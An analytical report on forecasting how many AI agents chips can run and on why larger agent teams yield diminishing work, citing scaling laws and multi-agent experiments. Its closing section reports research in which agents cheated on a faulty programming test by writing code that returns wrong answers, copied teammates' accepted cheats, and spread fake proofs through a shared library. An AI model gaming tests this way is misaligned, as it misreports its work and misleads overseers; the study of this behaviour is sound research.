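AI laboratories' own agents compete with customers' agents for chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Doubling every month for a year would be an increase of about 4,000-fold, so this rate can't last long, but it shows how quickly internal use could take capacity from customers.

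### Will there be a shortage or a glut?

Hardware forecasts estimate when a given number of agents could run at once. Whether that many will run depends on demand, and the evidence on demand is mixed.

Epoch AI argued in May that a shortage was near. It reported that Google's token use and an estimate of the world's total had both grown about tenfold in a year, while supply had grown 3.4-fold. To estimate the level of demand, it started from 30 million software developers, 47% of whom used AI daily. If all these daily users consumed as much as staff at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could have supplied 20 billion output tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with inputs of 25,000 and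 500 million with inputs of 128,000.

A variation on the growth formula shows when demand would overtake supply:

t = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

If both estimates describe the end of 2025 and inputs average 25,000 tokens, demand exceeds supply in about five months using the higher demand figure and in just over three years using the lower one. With 128,000-token inputs, the higher figure is already eight times supply, and the lower one exceeds supply in ten months. The evidence is therefore compatible with a shortage that exists today or one that begins in 2029.

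Growth in tokens also exaggerates growth in the work that chips must do. The totals probably include input tokens, and most of an agent's input comes from the cache. A shift from chat to agents could therefore increase token use by a larger factor than the demand for chips.

Prices are better evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in 2026. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and is paying up to $15 billion a year for xAI's capacity. The higher rental price is compatible with the 47% quarterly fall in the price of performance, because better models get far more out of each chip-hour.

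The case for a glut rests on the gap between two of Li and Bye's figures. Selling a fifth of the expected capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenue will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually. *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of Nathan Benaich's annual report on the industry, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Even at fivefold annual growth, revenue would take 7 to 12 months after the end of 2027 to reach $2.6 to $5.3 trillion.

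The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that prices stay at current levels. If the price of today's performance fell 13-fold over a year, the same agent-hours would bring in $200 to $400 billion, well under the $1 trillion projection. Revenue would then stay on trend only if customers bought far more agent-hours or paid more for better models. The revenue gap is therefore a sign that prices will fall, not necessarily that chips will sit idle.

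The evidence from 2026 points to a shortage, at least for the largest models. The argument for a glut is about chips that will mostly arrive later, so the shortage could be followed by a glut. The number of agents running stays close to what the hardware allows during a shortage, but could fall years behind it during a glut.

### A worked range of dates

A forecast needs a precisely defined target before it can have a date. One such target is for the AI chips in operation to be able to serve 100 million concurrent agents on 2026 frontier models, counting only the chips that companies set aside for agents. The starting point is Li and Bye's range of 33 to 171 million agents on all the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027, which has a geometric mean of about 75 million.

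The share of chips used for agents is a guess. The low value of 20% comes from Li and Bye's assumption about paid use, and the high value of 50% is close to Forkast's figure for all inference. Each case adds a delay of 4.5 months between shipment and operation, halfway between one and two quarters.

| | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents if all chips ran them, end of 2027 | 33 million | 75 million | 171 million |
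| Share of chips set aside for agents | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Agents on those chips | 6.6 million | 26 million | 86 million |
| Increase needed | 15-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Growth per year after 2027 | 2.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Growth time needed | 3.0 years | 1.1 years | 0.1 years |
| Date, including the delay | May 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 |

The slow and fast cases are extreme because they set every input low or every input high. Trying all 27 combinations of three starting counts, three shares and three growth rates gives a fairer range. The formula gives a date for each combination, and if all 27 are equally likely, the median date is July 2029. Leaving out the three earliest and three latest dates gives a range from September 2028 to June 2030, which covers 78% of the combinations.

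Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in its chip figures with a larger version of this method, called Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results is the uncertainty interval. For memory estimates, Epoch AI also gives more weight to draws that agree with known facts, such as Nvidia's statement that it had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025.

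Drawing each input independently can make the range of dates too narrow. If AI revenue disappointed, for example, companies might buy fewer chips and take longer to install them. Slow growth and long delays would then tend to occur together, making late dates more likely than independent draws suggest.

For this target, the starting count adds the most uncertainty to the date. Varying it alone, with the other inputs at their central values, moves the date by 16 months, compared with 9 months for the share of chips and 7 for the growth rate. A published figure for how many agents a chip serves on a closed frontier model would therefore help more than a better growth trend. For a target of 10 billion agents, the growth rate would matter most, moving the date by about 31 months.

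The electricity required makes the central date look optimistic. The chips behind the starting estimate need about 31 gigawatts for the accelerators alone. Growing 3.8-fold without efficiency gains would raise that to 118 gigawatts by mid-2029. Even if new chips doubled the number of agents per watt across the whole fleet, the requirement would be 59 gigawatts, nearly twice the figure for the end of 2027.

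Slower spending growth could delay the date too. If spending stopped growing after 2027 and agent capacity slowed as in the earlier flat-spending example, the central date would move from June 2029 to about August 2030.

The choice of model has a larger effect than any of these. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, and substituting it for the frontier models moves the central date more than two and a half years earlier, to about the end of October 2026. By that definition, the world has probably passed the target already.

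## Why more agents do not mean proportionally more work

If chips can serve 100 million agents, those agents can work on 100 million separate jobs at once. When many agents share one job, each gets less done, sometimes far less. Engineers who built computers with many processors faced the same problem decades ago, and their formulas apply to agents with little change.

### Work that can't be split

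Amdahl's law gives the most that a team can gain when part of a job has to happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can divide, and N is the number of agents. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, 5 of which go to work that can't be divided, such as choosing the overall design and merging the finished parts. A hundred agents finish the other 95 hours of work in 0.95 hours, so the whole job takes 5.95 hours, a speed-up of about 17. A thousand agents give a speed-up of 19.6, and no number of agents can give more than 20, because the job always takes at least 5 hours.

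A team of N agents can reach half of the ideal N-fold speed-up only if at most about 1/N of the work cannot be split among them. For a million agents and a job that would take one agent a million hours, that limit is about one hour of work.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, of which 18 were independent in the most parallel version and 16 depended on each other in the most serial version. As the law predicts, extra agents sped up the parallel tasks the most and the serial ones hardly at all. Even on the parallel tasks, the typical speed-up of 2.2 was significantly below Amdahl's limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone did not fall significantly short.

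Part of the shortfall in such teams can come from duplicated reading. *SquidAgent* (2026) points out that a single agent explores a project once and then reuses what it has read, while parallel agents each have to rediscover the same conventions. If one agent needs 20 minutes to read a project and 20 minutes for each of five independent changes, it finishes in two hours. Five agents that each read the project and make one change finish in 40 minutes, which is three times as fast, but they use 200 agent-minutes instead of 120.

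### The cost of keeping agents consistent

Amdahl's law never predicts that an extra agent will slow the team down. The universal scalability law does, because it adds a cost for keeping every agent up to date with the others' changes. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, writes it as:

output = N ÷ (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The formula gives output as a multiple of what a single agent produces. Sigma (σ) is the share of work that has to go through a single point, and kappa (κ) is the overhead of keeping agents consistent with each other. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law, with σ as the share of work that can't be split.

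Gunther derives the law from a queue in which machines break down and one repairman fixes them in turn. If we replace the machines with agents and the repairman with a coordinator, σ is easy to estimate. If an agent works for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of the coordinator's time, σ is 1/20, or 0.05. The coordinator can handle one request a minute, and a single agent makes one every 20 minutes, so a team's output approaches 20 times one agent's as the team grows but never exceeds it.

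If κ is 0.0005, every added agent lengthens the 100-hour job by three minutes, because the whole team has one more set of changes to take in. The table shows the effect of this small delay.

| Agents | Output with σ = 0.05, κ = 0 | Output with σ = 0.05, κ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,900 | 19.8 | 1.0 |

Output peaks at √((1 − σ) ÷ κ) agents, which is about 44 here. A team of about 1,900 agents, the square of that number, produces no more than one agent working alone. Doubling the team size at which output peaks requires cutting κ to a quarter of its value.

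Both σ and κ depend on the task. Gunther lists text search and read-only queries as work where both are zero, and updates to shared records as work where both are above zero. Agents that all edit the same program are in the second group. Giving each agent its own copy of the files lowers κ during the work, but someone then has to merge the copies, which raises σ.

Language models show some evidence of such a peak. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The paper attributes the fall to coordination overhead. But the percentages fit a test of 51 questions, which would make the fall a difference of four questions. Accuracy on a test also doesn't measure how much work the agents get done.

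### How many links a team needs

Keeping agents consistent gets harder as their number grows, because the number of possible links between them grows faster. If every agent can talk to every other, N agents have N(N − 1) ÷ 2 links, which is 4,950 for 100 agents. A tree, in which each agent except the top one reports to one coordinator, needs only N − 1 links, or 99. For 1,000 agents, the totals are 499,500 and 999.

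Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, stress that the larger figure counts possible links, and that real teams may use few of them. Their design has a coordinator and specialised agents, modelled on the "surgical team" of human programmers that the software engineer Frederick Brooks described. It matched other agent systems on quality and token use but took longer to finish. They found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but the total number of tokens for the same application kept rising as they added agents.

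A tree's shape matters as well as its number of links. If one coordinator has all 99 links, the other agents must wait for it. With nine sub-coordinators, each in charge of ten workers, there are still 99 links but no agent has more than 11. However, a message between workers in different branches now travels farther, crossing four links. In a tree with a million workers and ten agents under each coordinator, it can cross 12. If each crossing lost 5% of the relevant detail, for example, only 54% would arrive.

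### Agents that make the same mistakes

Sometimes several agents answer the same question and a program combines their answers. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure the loss with a formula that Kish published in 1965 for samples whose members resemble each other:

effective team size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

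The effective team size is the number of fully independent agents whose average would be as reliable as the team's. It depends on rho (ρ), the average correlation between two agents' errors. When ρ is 0.1, the effective size is about 9 for 100 agents and 9.9 for 1,000. Adding more agents cannot raise it above 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 in this case.

The limit disappears if correlation falls as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted a correlation of roughly 0.4 divided by the fourth root of N, the number of agents, when agents answered some maths problems without seeing each other's answers. On that curve, 100 agents are equivalent to about 7 independent agents and 10,000 to about 25, though this extends the curve far beyond the 30 agents they tested.

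Bertalanič and Fortuna treat answers from separate runs as uncorrelated by construction. This is right for a single question, since no run affects another, but misleading across many questions because copies of a model share its blind spots. On one multiple-choice test, agents scored about 0.97 out of 1 for agreement before they had seen each other's answers.

Of the changes tested, only mixing models raised the ceiling. Suppose 50 agents run one model and 50 run another that is equally good, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between them. Each group is worth 8.5 independent agents, so the team is worth 17, compared with 9 if all 100 agents ran the same model.

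### Errors over many steps

A long task can fail even if every agent is good at its own part. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time.

Under the formula, the chance of success falls to one half at 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and at 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model completes.

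Extra agents can also break the chain of errors by checking each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate agent call and repeated the call until one answer led by k votes. The chance of choosing a wrong move is then:

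error = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ)

At 99% reliability, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the system would still fail the full puzzle about two times in three. A lead of four leaves about one error in 96 million moves, and the system would solve the puzzle 99% of the time, using roughly four calls per move. The real system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

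The method needs a task that someone has already divided into small steps, and copies whose errors are mostly independent. If every copy makes the same wrong move, voting selects that move. The system therefore also discarded badly formed answers, because the researchers regarded them as a sign of errors that several copies might share.

Real agents may not fail at a constant rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's chance of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human, then concluded in 2026 that it falls as the task goes on.

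Zhao shows that the success curves behind this revision can't establish whether individual tasks get easier as they go on. If half of all tasks have a 2% chance of failure at each step and half have 0.1%, the average failure rate at the first step is 1.05%. After 100 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the tasks still running is 0.34%, although no task has become easier. In Zhao's experiments, two models did worse on the same opening steps when those steps belonged to a longer task. The 37% figure may therefore be too optimistic for an agent whose reliability was measured on short tasks.

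### Trammell's argument about research

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress rely on huge numbers of automated researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from March 2025, argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. These would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more researchers. An intelligence explosion happens if this loop keeps speeding up.

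Standard growth models allow for some duplicated effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the pace of progress proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. When λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but the pace has no upper limit. For example, if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress 41% faster, and a million times the effort makes it a thousand times faster.

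In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that there must be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research. A second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second copy of a research paper adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful parts and combine the results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds.

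Trammell calls the means of sharing out research "parallelization technology" and adds it to the model:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, the amount that parallelization technology can put to use)

If today's methods can use 10,000 researchers, a million will achieve no more than 10,000 would. What happens after automation then depends on how fast the methods improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard result holds.
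- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. If each training run takes a month and depends on the result of the last, a laboratory can complete only 12 a year, however many agents it has. More chips allow more of these sequences to run in parallel, but only faster technology shortens each one. The second reason is that agents must avoid repeating each other's plans and learn from each other's results.

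Past growth rates can't rule out a stall in progress, because human researchers were probably too few to reach the ceiling, though this doesn't mean progress will stall. Even a mild ceiling could matter. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations, and one of the two conditions for it is that the returns to more efficient AI labour exceed 1. The central estimate of these returns is 1.07, so a 7% fall in λ from its past value would bring them below 1.

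### The strongest replies

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same weights and context and don't need years of training. In the earlier example, one agent could read the project for 20 minutes and then split into five copies. The job would still take 40 minutes but use 120 agent-minutes instead of 200. Trammell accepts that the switch from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump, but there would still be a limit, though a higher one. A drawback of shared context is that copies that have read the same things are more likely to make the same mistakes.

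A laboratory could also run its agents faster instead of running more of them. Faster agents shorten the part of a job that can't be split, while extra agents don't. On Dean's assumptions for *AI 2027*, a thousand chips could run either 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 agents at 1,350. On a job that is 95% splittable, Amdahl's law gives the larger group a speed-up of 20 over one agent at 45 tokens a second. The smaller group's speed-up is 589, a factor of 19.6 from having 1,000 agents multiplied by 30 from their higher speed, and it produces only a fifteenth as many tokens.

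This reply is strong for work that is mostly thinking, but much weaker for work that waits on tools or experiments. If tools take 60% of the time, as in the TraceLab sessions, a model 30 times as fast would finish the work only 1.6 times as fast.

Agents could also improve the methods of dividing work, for example by building accurate simulators so that many tests can run at once. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams as an example of existing parallelization technology. How much more work additional agents can do depends mainly on whether these methods improve fast enough as the number of agents grows. In the universal scalability law, making the optimal team ten times larger requires a κ a hundred times smaller, and agents would also have to divide the research on reducing κ among themselves.

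Other replies don't depend on the number of agents. Better research taste, meaning better judgement about which experiments to run, yields more progress per experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how quickly AI models' taste improves and put the result into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The share of simulations in which taste alone caused accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%, though the paper calls this a naive extrapolation. Trammell agrees that better taste could speed up research and expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones.

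These replies make a complete stall seem less likely, but they also weaken the case for measuring progress by the number of agents. Tadepalli makes a similar point about quality, finding it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could match one exceptional AI researcher.

As of September 2026, the evidence didn't show a self-sustaining loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell, calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% and think it has been rising. Trammell suggests testing the ceiling directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

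### Work that escapes the limits

Unrelated jobs avoid nearly all of these losses. If 1,000 customers each need a different report, 1,000 agents can write them without exchanging a message, and one agent's mistake spoils only one report. A team can also take on a larger job instead of finishing the same job sooner. For that case Gunther gives Gustafson's law:

speed-up = σ + (1 − σ)N

With σ at 0.05, 100 agents do 95 times as much work as one agent in the same time, compared with a speed-up of 17 on a job of fixed size. The law assumes that only the splittable part of the work grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to agents that handle a larger number of routine problems in the time available.

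Running many agents also helps on problems whose answers are easy to check. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 500 have a 99% chance. A checker picks out the right answer, so failed attempts use computing time but don't damage the result. Mathematical proofs suit this approach because a program can check each one, and teams of agents have already produced some very long proofs. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models run efficiently than with designing new model architectures. But if every copy of an agent lacks an idea the problem requires, a thousand more attempts may all fail.

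When only a person can judge the results, the reviewing can't be divided among more agents. Suppose each job takes an agent an hour and a reviewer five minutes. One reviewer can keep up with 12 agents, so a million agents working around the clock would need about 83,000 reviewers at any moment, or 350,000 people on 40-hour weeks.

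## Controlled experiments on larger groups of agents

Theory offers several reasons why a team might stop improving as it grows, but it takes experiments to show which of them matter at a given size. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

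- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a debate team, every agent can message every other, and they try to agree over several rounds.
- In a coordinator team, a coordinator divides the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents message each other.

Teams in the main comparison had at most four agents. The table gives each team's change relative to the single agent's success rate, so +81% on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

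| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (debate) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (debate) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (coordinator) |
| Fixing real software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
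| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Across all the teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads a company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks don't split up this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

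The study's best-known figures are for error amplification, 17.2-fold for independent agents and 4.4-fold for agents with a coordinator. Kim and colleagues estimated these from the agents' written traces, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Failure rates differed much less. Based on the study's average success rates, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% (1.18 times as many), and teams with a coordinator 53.7% (1.01 times as many).

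A coordinator reduced some kinds of error. In 16 to 25% of cases, single agents failed to use a fact they had already established, compared with 8.3% for coordinator teams. Coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 12.4% of cases for hybrid teams and 1.8% for coordinator teams.

### Predicting whether a team will help

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the success rate from the language model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms determine whether more agents help:

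effect of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.17, which the study converts to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, extra agents tend to make results worse, because there is little room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. The threshold is approximate because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

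The model picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the cases held back for testing, compared with 54% for a model using only the language model's ability and 20% for random choice. But the held-back cases came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit the model, and it predicted success rates poorly on a set not used to fit it. Measuring how a team coordinates added very little, since the full model explained 37% of the variation in success rates and a version with only ability, tools and number of agents explained 36%.

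The 45% threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on the software and command-line tasks. It works less well on other tasks. For example, debate helped slightly on office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The command-line tasks also show that a low single-agent success rate isn't enough for a team to help, because the work has to be divisible too. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

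A smaller test ran up to nine agents on two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when the agents debated, and its gains with a coordinator shrank beyond five agents.

### Measuring effective team size

Kim and colleagues' independent teams show that several agents can be worth less than one. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured effective team size for agents that all answer the same question. They tested teams of up to 30 on multiple-choice questions, graduate-level science questions and difficult arithmetic problems, without tools. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their law has two parameters, c and β (beta):

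effective team size = N ÷ (1 + c(N − 1)N^−β)

This is the earlier formula for correlated errors, with the correlation set to cN^−β. The parameter c sets how similar the agents' answers are, and β sets how quickly that similarity fades as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation is constant and the effective size has a ceiling of 1 ÷ c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the number of agents only when β is at least 1.

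Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated a team's effective size mainly from the spread of its final answers. A unanimous team has an effective size of 1, and a team split evenly between two answers has an effective size of 2. The table applies their fitted values for the model Qwen2.5-7B to a team of 30.

| Task and method | c | β | Effective size of 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, debate | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
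| Arithmetic, debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Arithmetic, each agent rechecks its own answer | 0.34 | 0.25 | 5.8 |

Even the 5.8 is on the high side, because it counts different wrong answers as diversity. When Bertalanič and Fortuna considered only whether answers were right or wrong, the effective size had a fixed upper limit under every method.

#### A worked pilot

A developer can estimate both parameters from a few small teams. Each measured effective size gives a correlation:

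correlation = (N ÷ effective size − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

Suppose two agents have an effective size of 1.56 and five have 2.62. The correlations are 0.282 and 0.227. Because the correlation follows cN^−β, two measurements are enough to find both parameters:

β = ln(0.282 ÷ 0.227) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2) = 0.24

c = 0.282 × 2^0.24 = 0.33

The law then predicts an effective size of about 5.7 for 30 agents and 7.2 for 60, so the second 30 agents would add only 1.5. If the pilot had instead found effective sizes of 1.28 for two agents and 1.55 for five, the correlation would have been nearly the same in both groups. β would be about 0.01 and 30 agents would have an effective size of 1.8, so the developer could stop at five.

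Bertalanič and Fortuna ran pilots with two, three and five agents and used them to predict results for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5.5% and 11.9% for the three model families they tested.

Reading other agents' answers added little accuracy. One agent alone solved about 10% of the arithmetic problems. Teams that could revise their answers solved 26 to 28%, whether the agents saw each other's answers or only their own. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent. Three to five agents were enough to get the full benefit on tasks that one agent usually got right, while harder tasks needed about ten.

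The law describes agents that all attempt the same question, so it can't show how much a team gains by dividing a job into different parts.

### A shared workspace for up to 128 agents

Messages between agents become a burden in large teams because each agent has more to read. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, replaced messages with a shared store called ScaleMAS. An agent can publish finished work with links to whatever it built on, search the store, or open a particular entry. Each search returns at most a fixed number of entries, however large the group.

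In one example, agents try to identify a pastor from clues about her degrees and a podcast. One agent publishes an entry naming a candidate, then a second entry that confirms one clue. Another agent finds the second entry by searching, follows its link to the first and combines both with its own findings, though nobody had assigned either agent a part of the job.

The store ranks entries by how well they match the search and by a weight, s, for how often later entries cite them:

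s after a citation = s + α(1 − s)

Alpha (α) is a fixed fraction. If it were 0.1, three citations would raise an entry's weight from 0 to 0.27. Weights also decay over time, so entries that agents stop using drop in the ranking. With eight agents, removing the weights lowered accuracy on web research from 60.0% to 40.8%.

The tasks were web research, mathematical proofs that a program checks, software repairs, and a new test in which agents search software manuals for 20 planted contradictions. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, gains levelled off at different points:

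| Tasks | One agent | 16 agents | Where gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 38.1% | 65.3% | Still rising at 16, the largest group tested |
| Proofs | 24.0% | 56.0% | After 16, staying just below 60% up to 128 |
| Contradictions | 4.1% | 29.4% | Still rising at 128, with 50.9% |

On software repairs, gains stopped after eight agents.

The contradiction test shows that output can rise much more slowly than the number of agents, even when a design scales well. On average, one agent found 0.8 of the 20 contradictions, 16 agents found 5.9 and 128 found 10.2, so the number found per agent fell from 0.8 to 0.37 and then 0.08. The scoring favours large groups because it doesn't penalise false reports, and more agents can submit more guesses.

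Older designs did much worse. On the same test, agents that debated or that each read a shared context in full never found more than 7% of the contradictions. On proofs, debate's performance peaked at 32 agents and declined with more.

Qi and colleagues also separated the benefit of sharing from the benefit of running more agents. They gave four agents the shared store, then stores that only their owners could read, then no store.

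| Four agents with | Web research | Proofs | Software repairs | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared store | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Private stores | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No store | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

On web research, about half of the 17-point improvement came from reading other agents' work. The other half came from keeping organised notes, which a single agent can also do.

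The groups of 128 agents used only the small model and were tested on two of the four tasks. Tests with the stronger Claude-5-Sonnet stopped at eight agents. At that size, its score on a harder version of the contradiction test had risen from 10.6% to 57.5%.

### Token use in teams of up to 32

Wu and colleagues gave every agent a fixed role, the opposite of ScaleMAS's approach. Their November 2026 study varied the team from 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, such as a shop and a library system. They used one model, Kimi K2, and kept the instructions the same throughout. Tokens per agent were lowest near eight agents for seven of the applications and at about six agents for cinema booking.

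That minimum doesn't identify the best team size, because idle agents use few tokens and adding them can lower the average. The sweep didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner, so it can't show where useful output levels off.

The researchers did measure quality when they tested their coordinator design on five applications, but they didn't vary the number of agents. The design completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles. The coordinator design also used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took nearly six times as long.

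The coordinator design completed 85.7% of the functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, but took a third longer. Claude Code used almost as many tokens. The 3.7-point lead means little, because the same design scored 78% on an equipment-lending application in the comparison with MetaGPT and 100% in the comparison with Claude Code.

### How cheating spreads between agents

All these designs let agents build on each other's work, so bad work can also spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this with 17 experiments whose designs and predictions he registered in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

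Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to get round a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

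Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. After an honest agent warned the team, 20% cheated if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it had.

The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but with so few cases, its true rate of cheating could be as high as about 3.5%.

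#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code that failed the faulty test. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% where they posted warnings.

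The planted agent can't have caused all of this cheating. In that first round, only its six neighbours could see its code, and they made up about 3% of the 191 agents that weren't planted. At least 8% must therefore have cheated for another reason. One possible reason is that they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

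The networks also worked on only two problems, one of which no agent cheated on. If the 2% includes networks that worked on that problem, the gap between 2% and 44% partly reflects a difference between the problems. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

#### Why this matters for large teams

A larger team is more likely to contain at least one cheater. In teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. At that rate, the chance of at least one cheat is 12% among 10 agents and 96% among 256. If every agent reads the same record, one cheat can spread to the whole team. The technology site tbreak reports that this happened in an uncontrolled Google DeepMind run with 100 agents, where fake proofs spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes.

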